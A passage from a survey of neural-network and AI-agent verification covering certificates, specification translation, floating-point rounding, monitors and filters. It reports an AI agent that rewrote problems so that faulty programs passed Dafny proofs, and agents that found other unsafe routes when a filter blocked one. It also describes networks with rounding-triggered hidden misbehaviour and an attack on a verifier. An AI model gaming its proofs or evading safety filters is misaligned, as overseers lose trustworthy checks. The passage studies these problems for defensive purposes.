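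- On: x ≥ 3, so a lemma shows that the first ReLU is on too. The equations are y₁ = x − 1 and y₂ = x − 3. Multiplying the first by 1 and the second by −1 and adding them gives y₁ − y₂ = 2, which again contradicts y₁ − y₂ ≥ 2.1.

For each branch, the certificate lists the multipliers that produce the contradiction. Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever a set of linear constraints has no solution. Without having to search for anything, the checker confirms that the branches cover every case and that the lemmas are valid, then multiplies each branch's constraints by the listed multipliers and adds them to verify the contradiction.

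In a test by Marabou's developers on 113 queries for which Marabou had reported a proof, some of the certificates were wrong, probably because of rounding errors, although the verdicts were right. Marabou's original checker also uses rounded arithmetic, so it could in principle accept a faulty certificate.

*Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes a new checker in Imandra that uses exact arithmetic. The 2024 work on this checker proved in Imandra that its central step is sound, meaning that a valid list of multipliers rules out a solution. It also proved some properties of the rest of the checker, but not yet its full correctness. In a comparison, both checkers accepted all of Marabou's certificates. Cordeiro and colleagues note that exact arithmetic makes checking slower.

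More recent work extends certificates to other methods. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) covers verifiers that first simplify the network. Its certificates combine a proof that the simplified network satisfies the specification with a proof that the simplified network over-approximates the original. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes certificates that use exact fractions and also cover bound propagation and the inequalities that a verifier adds during its search.

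The fastest verifiers may still not produce certificates. In a 2025 comparison, Cordeiro and colleagues listed certificates as a feature of Marabou but not of α,β-CROWN. Vehicle does not use certificates yet, but Daggitt and colleagues expect that a prover could check them, which would remove the need to trust Marabou.

A correct certificate proves only that a set of constraints has no solution. If the verifier parses the ONNX file or the query incorrectly, those constraints don't match what the file or query specifies.

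### Translations written by language models

Formal specifications usually begin as English sentences, and researchers increasingly use language models to translate them into formulas. Suppose the braking car must be stopped whenever it is within 1 metre of the wall. The correct formula is "always, if near, then stopped", but a language model might write "always, if stopped, then near". This second formula is syntactically correct and neither contradictory nor trivially true, but a car that never stops satisfies it, even if it drives into the wall.

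In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) measured how often a formula passes such basic checks without having the intended meaning. Their language model first writes the requirement in a restricted form of English with keywords such as "always" and "until". An ordinary program then converts this into linear temporal logic. The conversion preserved the meaning of all 15 million formulas they tested, so wrong meanings come from the language model or from the system's attempts to repair its output.

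An automatic check confirmed that 86% of the formulas were neither contradictory nor always true, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. If both figures refer to the same set of outputs, about two-thirds of the formulas that passed the check differed in meaning from the reference. Some of these may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

Quansah and Bonnah also used the check in training. They rewarded the model for formulas that passed and reduced the reward when its output needed repairs. The reward did not compare a formula's meaning with that of the reference, but removing this stage of training still lowered the share of formulas equivalent to the reference by more than 30% in relative terms.

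Measured accuracy is much higher when the test is easier. In *VeriTrans*, Liu, Srivastva and colleagues (2026) translated 2,100 descriptions into propositional logic, which has no operators for time. They counted a translation as correct if a solver gave the expected answer on whether all the conditions could hold together. By this measure, 94.5% were correct, with a higher rate for descriptions that have a solution (99.8%) than for contradictory ones (89.1%). One possible reason is that leaving out a condition can remove a contradiction but never create one. A formula with the wrong meaning can also pass, since many different formulas have solutions.

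Liu and colleagues added a round-trip check, in which the model translates the formula back into English and a program compares the wording with the original. They kept the 68% of translations that scored at least 75% for similarity. About 94% of these were correct, no better than for all translations. The comparison depends largely on which words the two texts share, so "if near, then stopped" and "if stopped, then near" could score as almost identical. Liu and colleagues state that the check does not test whether the formula and the original sentence mean the same thing.

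When a language model writes both the translation and the proof, it can make the proof succeed by changing the problem. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (Lahiri, 2026) tested this on 206 short Python programs, half of them correct and half with known bugs. An AI agent translated each program into Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and looked for a proof. When the agent could translate and prove in one go, it "proved" 98% of the correct programs and 98% of the faulty ones.

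Lahiri then divided the work into stages and hid the goal from the agent during translation, so the agent could not adapt the translated program to the result it was supposed to prove. Automatic checks also prevented it from altering the program while it searched for a proof. This version gave a verdict on 128 programs, and 92% of those verdicts were right. Most errors came from wrong assumptions about a program's inputs. A language model that judged each program without a proof was right 72% of the time.

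The system treats a program as buggy only if Dafny proves that a particular input violates the specification; a failed proof is not evidence of a bug. One example program should add 1 to every number in a list and then take the average, but a faulty version adds 1 only to the total. For the list [0, 0], the faulty version returns 1/2 instead of 1. A programmer can run the original Python program on this list and confirm the bug without trusting the translation.

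Familiar examples can also help people check a specification, and Lahiri suggests that users look at these instead of reading formulas. For the braking car, an engineer could describe a run in which the car drives through the wall without stopping. This run violates the correct formula but satisfies the reversed one, which exposes the mistake.

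## Does a proof about the model hold for the running system?

Even when the translation and the verifier are correct, a proof covers only the model. The real machine rounds numbers, takes time to compute, and has to convert distances or images into the network's numerical inputs. It also moves through a world that the equations describe only roughly. If the model doesn't match the machine or its surroundings in any of these respects, a valid proof may not apply to the running system.

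### Rounding and the order of addition

Network verifiers usually treat weights and signals as real numbers. Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a fixed number of binary digits and rounds after every operation. The next number after 2⁵³ that the 64-bit format can represent is 2⁵³ + 2, so a computer rounds 2⁵³ + 1 back to 2⁵³. It therefore gets 0 for 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ if it adds first, but 1 if it subtracts first.

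*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to explain why the same network can give different outputs on different machines. Every neuron adds up many products, and the order of the additions depends on the processor, the software library and even the number of inputs processed together. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the ONNX format does not record this order. Some runtimes also switch between several algorithms for convolution, or merge neighbouring layers to save time.

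Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. For example, the function SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases mathematically as x grows. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) shows that in 32-bit arithmetic, its value falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust, then used the verifier to find the permitted change that came closest to altering the predicted class. Finally, they added random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels until rounding errors changed the class. The method found such images for several PyTorch implementations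 of the same network, each with its own rounding errors.

### Networks that misbehave only on some machines

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on the machine. They took a classifier for handwritten digits and added a "detector" neuron that computes a sum like the one above. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic. Further neurons use this result to switch the network between answering normally and giving wrong classes. One such network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

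Three other networks behave differently depending on the order of addition. The table shows how many of eight computing environments triggered the bad behaviour, and how many of ten verifier configurations detected it. The environments combined two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes.

| What the detector reacts to | Environments that triggered it | Configurations that detected it |
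|---|---|---|
| 32-bit or 64-bit numbers | One of the two formats | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

With PyTorch on a graphics processor, the accuracy of the easy version rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when the computer processed ten images at a time instead of one.

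Some of these verifiers allow for rounding, but only to ensure that their bounds contain the exact real-number output. Suppose a verifier uses 32-bit interval arithmetic to calculate 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right. Every step is exact, so it reports that the result is always 2. A machine that processes the same numbers in the order 1 + 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ rounds twice and gets 0. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are safe if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding rule and order of addition as the machine. If the order can vary, the bounds may miss possible outputs.

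### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

An attacker has to design such detectors, and they are unlikely to arise through training. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false robustness certificates in three image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. The certifier he tested was formally verified, but it assumed that the network computes with real numbers. He found false certificates only for image changes between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002 in size, and none among the test images at the sizes people normally care about, from 0.141 to 0.3.

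Murray produced them with a small change to the weights, which added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and cancelled this amount in the next layer. In real arithmetic, this has almost no effect. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 1/16 apart, so adding and then subtracting 1,000,000 can turn 1.53 into 1.5. The altered classifier was 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier passed 9,549 of 10,000 test images as robust. The search refuted 24 of these certificates. For a similarly altered network on the harder CIFAR-10 images, it refuted 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

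In a closed loop, tiny errors can add up. Suppose rounding makes the braking car creep forward at 0.0000001 metres per second when the exact speed is 0. This hardly matters in a proof that covers 40 seconds, but from 1 metre away the car would reach the wall after about 116 days. A proof for unlimited time that relies on the invariant x ≥ 1 would therefore be wrong about the real car. A rule that replaces every commanded speed below 0.001 with 0 would stop the creeping and restore the invariant.

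### Proofs that allow for rounding

One remedy is to prove a bound on the rounding error and subtract it from the safety margin, as with the error of a surrogate. The certifier that Murray tested compares the gap between the network's highest score and another class's score with L·ε, where ε is the size of the permitted change and L limits how fast the gap can shrink. Murray's new certifier requires the gap to exceed L·ε plus a bound on the rounding error that holds for every input in the region. He proved the theory in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is not verified.

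The table gives the percentage of test inputs that Murray's certifier could certify for 32-bit execution. For the last column, the certifier also used measurements from a 64-bit run of the network to tighten the error bound.

| Data | Assuming real numbers | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.7 | 95.5 | 95.7 |
| Fashion MNIST, clothing | 83.7 | 82.2 | 83.0 |
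| CIFAR-10, photographs | 46.1 | 18.9 | 33.0 |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.9 | 76.8 | 81.6 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.2 | 85.0 | 85.7 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.8 | 74.1 | 76.2 |

The large loss on CIFAR-10 seems to come from the size of its inputs. The rounding bound grows with input size, and the CIFAR-10 inputs are much larger relative to the permitted change. Network size does not explain the loss, because the network for EMNIST with 62 classes has the same architecture. With 16-bit numbers, which many accelerators use, the certifier could not certify anything.

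*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* describes the existing remedies for rounding as too inefficient for practical use.

This 2026 paper also notes that engineers mostly verify networks on servers and similar machines rather than on the embedded devices that will run them. Its claim about efficiency seems too broad for networks like Murray's, since Murray's certifier takes only 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop. But his method covers only fully connected networks, and he lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, CORA and NNV among the tools that still assume real arithmetic.

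Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural-network code in C, from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the right answer for 11% of them and a wrong answer for 3%.

Quantised networks avoid part of the problem. In fixed-point arithmetic, as *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) defines it, every number is a whole number divided by a fixed power of 2. Adding such numbers gives the same total in any order, provided no intermediate result overflows. The proof must then be about the quantised network, because rounding the weights changes the function the network computes.

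Engineers can also fix the environment so that the machine always performs the same operations in the same order. Software libraries can do this, but *TAO* (2025) reports that they are slower and take engineering effort. The organisers of VNN-COMP check counterexamples in a fixed environment, running every submitted input through one version of ONNX Runtime on an ordinary processor, which makes their decisions repeatable. Since 2026, they have allowed a small tolerance on a network's outputs but none on its inputs. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that ONNX Runtime rounds too, so a counterexample very close to the limit could be valid in one runtime and invalid in another.

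### Late and irregular readings

The proofs about the braking car assume a reading every 0.5 seconds. If readings come every 2 seconds instead, a car that starts 4 metres from the wall drives at 2 metres per second until the next reading, by which time it has reached the wall.

Irregular readings can be dangerous even when a longer regular period is safe. With a reading exactly every 1.5 seconds, the car always stops at least half a metre from the wall. If it starts 4 metres away, for instance, it drives until it is 1 metre away and stays there. But if one reading comes early, after 0.5 seconds, the car is still 3 metres away and continues at 2 metres per second. If the next reading comes after the usual 1.5 seconds, the car has already reached the wall.

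A hybrid automaton that switches exactly every 1.5 seconds does not include this run, but a hybrid program that only limits the time between readings does. Prebet and colleagues also set only a maximum in their highway model, where the car may react at any time as long as it never waits longer than T. The car may keep its speed v only if it has enough room to travel for another T seconds and then brake. At 30 metres per second, raising T from 0.1 to 0.2 seconds therefore adds 3 metres to the required gap.

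Models also often leave out the delay between a reading and the resulting command. Suppose the braking car's computer needs the whole half second between readings to calculate a speed, and the car stands still until the first command arrives. Starting from 4 metres, its positions at successive readings are 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0.5 metres. The car stops before the wall, but the invariant x ≥ 1 no longer holds. To account for the delay, an engineer would have to add to the model's state the speed the car keeps while the computer calculates the next one, and prove a new invariant.

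### A highway car and its simulator

Prebet and colleagues show how a model and a simulator of the same system can differ. They took their task from a public case study that includes a written specification, a driving simulator called highway-env and trained networks. They modelled two cars in one lane and proved in KeYmaera X that a car that obeys certain conditions never hits the other, however long the trip lasts. The proof allows for varying reaction times and for brakes that do not always deliver full power.

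When Prebet and colleagues tried to apply this proof to the supplied networks, they found that the simulator did not match the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's configuration for these networks, it lowered a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car moving at 10 metres per second with a target of 20 would therefore respond to "brake" by speeding up to 15. Because the proof did not apply to these networks, they trained a new network that controlled the acceleration directly.

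The new network was not safe either. The verifier found 14,917 regions of states in which it could choose a forbidden action. The researchers started one simulation from each region and saw 538 crashes, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. When they made the car ahead brake hard, the number rose to 3,593.

They trace these failures largely to the simulator, where cars ahead rarely brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The simulator also always gives the car full braking power, although the specification allows for less, and seems to start from only a small part of the permitted situations.

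Prebet and colleagues then trained a smaller network with more emergency braking and more varied starts. It had no crashes in 1,000 random test runs in which the car ahead braked hard, but none of those runs started from a dangerous state. The verifier found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from these regions produced 8,713 crashes under the same conditions.

Some crashes seemed to contradict the proof, because they happened even when the car braked as hard as it could. They came from the simulator's use of Euler's method, which moves the car in short steps as if its speed were constant within each step. A car that brakes from 10 metres per second at 5 metres per second squared needs exactly 10 metres to stop. If each step uses the speed at its start, the simulated car needs 10.5 metres with 10 steps per second and 10.05 metres with 100. With an obstacle 10.2 metres away, only the coarser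 simulation shows a crash. In the study, these crashes disappeared with finer steps, but almost all the crashes that the network had caused remained.

Prebet and colleagues treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but they note that it can be the other way round. The comparison did not involve a real road. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes a robot arm for grasping space debris that researchers tested both in simulation and on a physical test rig. In simulation, the arm seemed to meet some requirements that the real hardware could not.

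### What the network's numbers stand for

A safety property usually concerns metres, speeds or pedestrians, while the network receives scaled numbers or pixels. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, describe the difficulty of connecting proofs about the two as the "embedding gap". They write the complete component as u(f(e(x))), where e turns a real quantity x into network inputs, f is the network, and u turns its outputs back into real quantities. This adds a middle step to the two-part proof rule described earlier:

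1. The system is safe if the complete component has a property Φ, stated in real units.
2. If a network has a property Ξ, stated in its own scaled numbers, the complete component has property Φ.
3. The trained network has property Ξ.

Suppose the braking car's network receives z = x/5 and returns a fraction w of the top speed, so the speed is v = 2w. Property Φ is that 0 ≤ 0.5·v ≤ x − 1 for distances x from 1 to 5 metres. Substituting x = 5z and v = 2w gives property Ξ, that 0 ≤ w ≤ 5z − 1 for z from 0.2 to 1.

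If the program supplies the distance in feet by mistake, the third statement remains true, but the car crashes. At 1 metre from the wall, the network receives 3.28, the input that should mean 3.28 metres, and outputs full speed. A car that starts 4 metres away drives at 2 metres per second all the way to the wall.

The second statement is easy to prove for the braking car, but neither network verifiers nor theorem provers suit it in general. Network verifiers cannot handle arbitrary conversion programs, and a person working in a theorem prover would struggle with a property about thousands of scaled inputs. Vehicle's compiler therefore derives the queries from Φ and the conversions. Prebet and colleagues also had to include scaling in their query, because their network receives positions and speeds divided by multiples of the speed limit.

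Discrete data cause a different problem. Suppose an input is 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". Cordeiro and colleagues explain that engineers often let the verifier consider every number from 0 to 1, because handling each case separately makes the query much slower. Ten such inputs would have 1,024 combinations. A proof over the whole range still holds for 0 and 1, but the verifier may report a violation at 0.5, which means neither "yes" nor "no".

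For a camera, nobody has a complete formula for e, so the perception-error bounds described earlier have to take its place.

### Monitors that check the model's assumptions

A run-time monitor can check whether the system behaves as its model predicts. If the braking car drives at speed u and the next reading comes after c seconds, the model requires that c ≤ 0.5 and that the distance has changed from x to x − u·c. The monitor can check both conditions against measurements, allowing for some sensor noise. In the space-debris case, the monitors detected the faults that researchers had deliberately introduced.

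A strict monitor may raise alarms too often to be useful. Prebet and colleagues wanted to use a shield that applies its safety check only while the surroundings behave as modelled, but the simulator differed from the model so often that this condition would have switched off the shield in most states. They relaxed the condition to check only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, and had to widen the permitted speed range because the simulator sometimes left it. When the car ahead braked hard, the first network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a shield and in none of 1,000 with this one.

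A learned controller may lack even basic limits. *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) compares 31 traditional controllers with 31 that use AI methods. The traditional controllers had blocks that enforce limits, for instance by capping a signal, but these were largely absent from the AI-based ones. Designers may have encouraged the same limits during training, but an engineer can no longer identify a component that enforces them.

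Detection can also come too late. If the braking car's timer takes 2 seconds and its monitor runs only when a reading arrives, the monitor reports the delay after the car has reached the wall. A separate clock that stops the car after 0.5 seconds would leave it 3 metres from the wall.

Even a prompt alarm helps only if a safe action is still possible. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and its proof assumes that it can brake at 10 metres per second squared. It needs 20 metres to stop, so a gap of 25 metres satisfies the invariant. On ice, the brakes achieve half that deceleration and the car needs 40 metres. A monitor that detects the weak braking only after it begins cannot prevent the collision, because the fallback relies on the same assumption as the proof.

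A monitor cannot detect every false assumption from the measurements. If the braking car's sensor always reads 1.2 metres too high, as in the earlier example, the measured distance still falls by exactly u·c between readings, so the monitor raises no alarm and the car hits the wall. Detecting the error would require another source of information about the car's position, such as a second sensor without the same fault.

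## What can be verified when the neural part is a language model?

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On each pass, the network reads the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In a language-model agent, some of this text consists of commands that another program carries out, such as sending an email or moving a robot.

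A language model's single pass over a text of fixed length can be written as an exact formula, so the encodings used for other networks apply in principle, but language models are too large for them in practice. Verifiers based on bound propagation normally keep all the weights and bounds in the memory of one graphics processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, calculate that the weights of one layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons take up about 4 GB. They cut peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks by dividing the weights between two processors, without changing the bounds. They tested fully connected and convolutional networks, not language models.

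Text also has no natural measure of distance. A verifier can check the braking car for every x between 4 and 5 metres, but there is no comparable range of words around "stop". Checking every text separately is infeasible because there are too many. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ texts of ten tokens.

Random sampling is another problem, because the same prompt can lead to many different answers. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, point out that existing verifiers expect one output per input and cannot handle a long series of random choices that each depend on the earlier ones. There is also no complete formula for a correct or harmless answer. *BEAVER* uses a substitute that a program can compute, such as a search for forbidden strings or a classifier, and its guarantees hold only relative to that substitute.

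### How far transformer verification has come

Language models are transformers, whose attention layers multiply pairs of numbers that both depend on the input. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, found a way to reuse the linear relaxation of ReLUs for these products. Suppose q and k both lie between 0 and 2. Their product is then at most 2q and also at most 2k. The smaller of these two bounds equals

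2q − ReLU(2q − 2k).

Replacing the ReLU with its lower line, α(2q − 2k), gives the linear bound 2(1 − α)q + 2αk, and the tool can tune α as it does for ordinary ReLUs.

Liu and colleagues tested this on classifiers with one to six layers that judge whether a review is positive, and on TinyBERT, a compact model. Each query allowed small changes to the list of numbers that represents one word. With six layers, the new method certified changes up to 3.6 times as large as those an earlier method could certify. They still describe transformer verification as at "a very early stage".

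Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, analysed larger models. They used polynomial zonotopes with added constraints, such as requiring the attention weights at each position to add up to 1. In some queries they checked whether the same token always receives the most attention, and in others whether the model's most probable next token stays the same, when every number that represents the prompt may change by up to ε.

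| Model and query | Parameters | ε | Certified | No counterexample found by attacks | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, attention in layer 1 | 124 million | 0.001 | 70% | 73% | 5 |
| GPT-2 small, attention in layer 2 | 124 million | 0.001 | 48% | 78% | 22 |
| GPT-2 medium, attention in layer 2 | 355 million | 0.0005 | 41% | 91% | 2,700 |
| GPT-2 small, next token among the 20 most probable | 124 million | 0.002 | 90% | 90% | 18 |
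| GPT-2 small, next token among all 50,257 | 124 million | 0.002 | 40% | – | – |

The next-token results cover the whole network, which Zhang and colleagues believe is a first for a network of this size. But the certified changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no text other than the original prompt.

Beyond the first layer, the certificates also depend on an error term that Zhang and colleagues estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Attacks on 450 cases found no false certificate, but the method is not guaranteed to be sound because the error term is only an estimate. Models with 70 billion parameters are more than 500 times as large as GPT-2 small.

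### Safety whatever the model outputs

Engineers can leave the language model out of the proof by assuming that it may output anything. Suppose a language model drives the braking car. A small program reads a speed u from each answer and passes it to the motor only if 0 ≤ 0.5u ≤ x − 1. If the answer breaks this condition, makes no sense or arrives late, the program sets the speed to 0. A hybrid program represents the language model as u := ∗, which assigns u an arbitrary value, so the earlier proof for the control envelope covers every possible answer, including any that an attacker provokes with a manipulated prompt.

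*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to office software. Developers often arrange an agent's work as a graph whose nodes are calls to a language model, uses of a tool, or steps that need a person's approval. Agentproof extracts this graph automatically from programs written in four common agent frameworks. Where a language model chooses the next step, the graph includes every branch.

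To check that every path to a sensitive tool includes human approval, Agentproof removes all the approval nodes from the graph and searches what remains. If the search reaches the tool, the path it found is a counterexample. This check is optional, and the basic version only confirms that the graph contains an approval node somewhere. For rules about order, such as requiring a review between two sensitive actions, Agentproof combines the graph with a finite automaton that tracks what has happened so far.

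Xavier and colleagues tested 18 workflows, and each check took less than a second even on graphs with 5,000 nodes. They found structural defects in 27% of the workflows and a missing human approval step in 55%. They had written the workflows themselves, so these figures don't measure how common such faults are in practice. The results also apply only while the graph stays the same, and some frameworks let agents change it during a run.

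If verification assumes that the language model can choose any available output, it can rarely prove that the task gets done. The braking car's language model could output 0 at every reading, so a model checker would refute "the car eventually comes within 1.1 metres of the wall". Agentproof can prove that every reachable node has some path to an exit, but this doesn't guarantee that the agent takes that path, because the language model could keep choosing a branch that loops back. An agent that does reach an exit may still have done the task incorrectly, for example by sending the wrong email.

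One remedy is to assume more about the model, for instance that it always uses at least half the permitted speed, but nobody can currently prove this of a large language model. Another is to have ordinary code ignore the language model at every fourth reading and use the small network N instead. The car then eventually comes within 1.1 metres whatever the language model outputs, though this guarantee comes entirely from N.

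Practical results show the same gap between safety and success. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and restrict agents. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely. When the filter blocked one unsafe route, the agents often found another. No other study has yet replicated this result.

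*Lean4Agent* (2026) describes a richer model of workflows, written in the theorem prover Lean 4, and uses it to check whether the steps fit together under stated assumptions. In tests that included difficult programming tasks, workflows that passed the check performed 11.94% better than those that failed, on average across five language models. This suggests that the check finds real design faults, but a workflow that passes can still fail at its task.

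### Markov chains from a model's actions

A Markov chain can show how likely an agent is to fail or succeed. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) extends COOL-MC, which builds such chains for small policies, to language models. For each state that the agent can reach, the extended tool describes the state in a prompt and reads an action from the model's answer. Storm then analyses the finished chain.

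The tests covered five language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. In one task, an agent crosses a frozen lake of 4 by 4 squares and slips sideways two-thirds of the time. With four of the models, the agent fell into the water with a probability of 96 to 98%, compared with 18% for a small network trained for the task. With the fifth, the probability was 0 because the agent stayed within four states and never reached the goal. The goal is at least six moves from the start, so reaching it means passing through at least seven states.

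The largest chain, from a simulated stock market, had 691 states and took about 11 minutes. The agent in it went bankrupt with a probability of 15%. Running the language model takes nearly all the time. A small model that writes out its reasoning before answering took more than four hours on the lake's 17 states.

Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, so the same prompt always produced the same answer. Their results are exact for that seed, prompt wording and program for reading the answers, but a different seed could produce a different chain. Each prompt contained only the current state. Most agents keep a record of earlier steps, and each distinct record would count as a separate state.

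Without a fixed seed, an engineer has to estimate the probability of each action. Suppose the braking car's language model drives without a filter and, as in the example of the failing brakes, any distance below 1 metre is unsafe. An engineer runs the prompt for the cell [1, 2) 1,000 times, and the model always answers "stop". A chain that uses the resulting estimate of 0 for "drive" would be safe. But at 95% confidence, the true probability could be as high as 0.3%. Over the 97 readings that the car spends in this cell, the risk would then be 1 − 0.997⁹⁷, or about 25%. To bring this upper bound on the risk below 1%, the engineer would need about 29,000 answers without a single "drive".

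Wadhwa and colleagues avoid this error by using the probabilities that the model calculates. Their method, BEAVER, keeps a tree of partial answers. It repeatedly takes the most probable unfinished answer, runs the model once and adds all the possible next tokens. When an answer is complete, a program checks whether it is acceptable. If the acceptable answers found so far have a total probability of 70%, the unacceptable ones 20% and the unfinished ones 10%, the probability of an acceptable answer lies between 70% and 80%. The bounds are sound throughout the search, so an engineer can stop it at any time.

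The method runs the network without encoding its neurons, so it worked on models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. In tests on toxic text, insecure code and leaks of private data, it identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. However, each result covers only one prompt. Wadhwa and colleagues have to sample prompts to make a claim about many of them, so that claim again holds only with some statistical confidence.

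In principle, a model checker could use such bounds directly. Storm supports Markov decision processes with a range of probabilities on each transition (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). If BEAVER bounded the probability of "drive" between 0.1% and 0.15% for one fixed prompt that covers the whole cell, the risk over 97 readings would be between 9% and 14%.

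### Checking a plan or program before use

An engineer can also have the language model write a complete plan in a restricted language and verify the plan before running it. Suppose the only permitted instruction for the braking car is "drive at speed u for t seconds", with u at least 0. The model proposes 2 metres per second for 1 second, then 1 metre per second for half a second. A checker adds up the distances and gets 2.5 metres, so a car that starts 4 to 5 metres from the wall ends 1.5 to 2.5 metres from it. If the task was to get within 3 metres, the checker has proved both safety and success, because the plan determines exactly how the car moves. The proof doesn't depend on the model's size or on how it produced the plan.

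In larger planning problems, the rules themselves need a formal description of when each action is possible and what it changes. Letting a language model write this description as well is risky. In one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues report, only 24.8 to 34.2% of translations from English into the planning language PDDL had the right meaning.

Even a short question can be translated incorrectly. *Formal Reasoning for Intelligent QA Systems* (Bui, Hua and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn students' questions into queries about a hand-built model of university rules. In one printed example, the question is whether a student can reach the third year within three semesters, but the matching query checks whether the student can graduate in that time.

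Programs are harder to check than short plans because they contain loops and can receive many inputs. In Lahiri's experiment with Python programs, the staged system proved 70% of the correct programs and refuted 46% of the faulty ones. About 6% of its proofs were for faulty programs. With CBMC, a checker that follows loops for a limited number of iterations, the system reported counterexamples for 63% of the faulty programs, and 90% of those reports were correct.

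A company that used the first version to decide which programs to release would hold back 30% of the correct ones and release some faulty ones. A model that writes its program directly in Dafny avoids the translation from Python. It can also write the proof, because Dafny rejects invalid steps. People would still have to check the specification, including its assumptions about the program's inputs, because wrong input assumptions caused most of the wrong verdicts in the experiment.

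### Symbolic interfaces and end-to-end robots

Zheng and colleagues propose that foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as language models) should assist a physical system without controlling it directly. A foundation model may turn camera images into an explicit list of objects and their relations, or suggest plans and specifications. Other software uses this list to select actions. Engineers verify the parts that have a precise meaning, including the contracts between components and the translations between representations. If a monitor detects that the assumptions no longer hold, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

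This makes the proofs feasible, but they depend on the list of objects being correct. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian missing from the list. The car can then hit the pedestrian even though the planner's reasoning is formally correct. They suggest labelling each entry with its source, its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is valid. In their agenda, they leave open how to preserve meaning when images are converted to symbols, and they report no test of the complete design.

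A vision-language-action model has no such list. It takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs movements directly, but engineers can still check those movements. For the braking car, a filter needs only the proposed speed and a distance from a separate sensor, so the envelope proof would work for an end-to-end model too. It is therefore feasible to verify limits on speed, force or position.

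A rule such as "never hand a knife to a child" is different because it refers to objects that do not appear in the motor commands. An engineer could add a second perception system for the filter, but the proof would then depend on that system's accuracy. The case for explicit interfaces is strong for such rules, but these interfaces may discard information that an end-to-end model could use. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge this loss but do not measure it.

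### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach, guaranteed safe AI. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification stated in terms of that model, and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate for an AI system's actions. The UK research agency ARIA launched a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, to develop the idea. In its original plan, AI systems help experts write the world models, and a "gatekeeper" lets an AI system act only within verified limits.

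Verification then requires encoding the part of the world that the language model affects, rather than the model itself. Critics such as Andrew Dickson doubt that anyone can do this accurately enough for the most serious risks. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, a verifier would need a faithful model of the human body and detailed measurements of its current state. Zheng and colleagues likewise consider full verification of general-purpose models "technically remote". The objection is weaker in narrow fields such as power grids, where engineers already have equations they can test.
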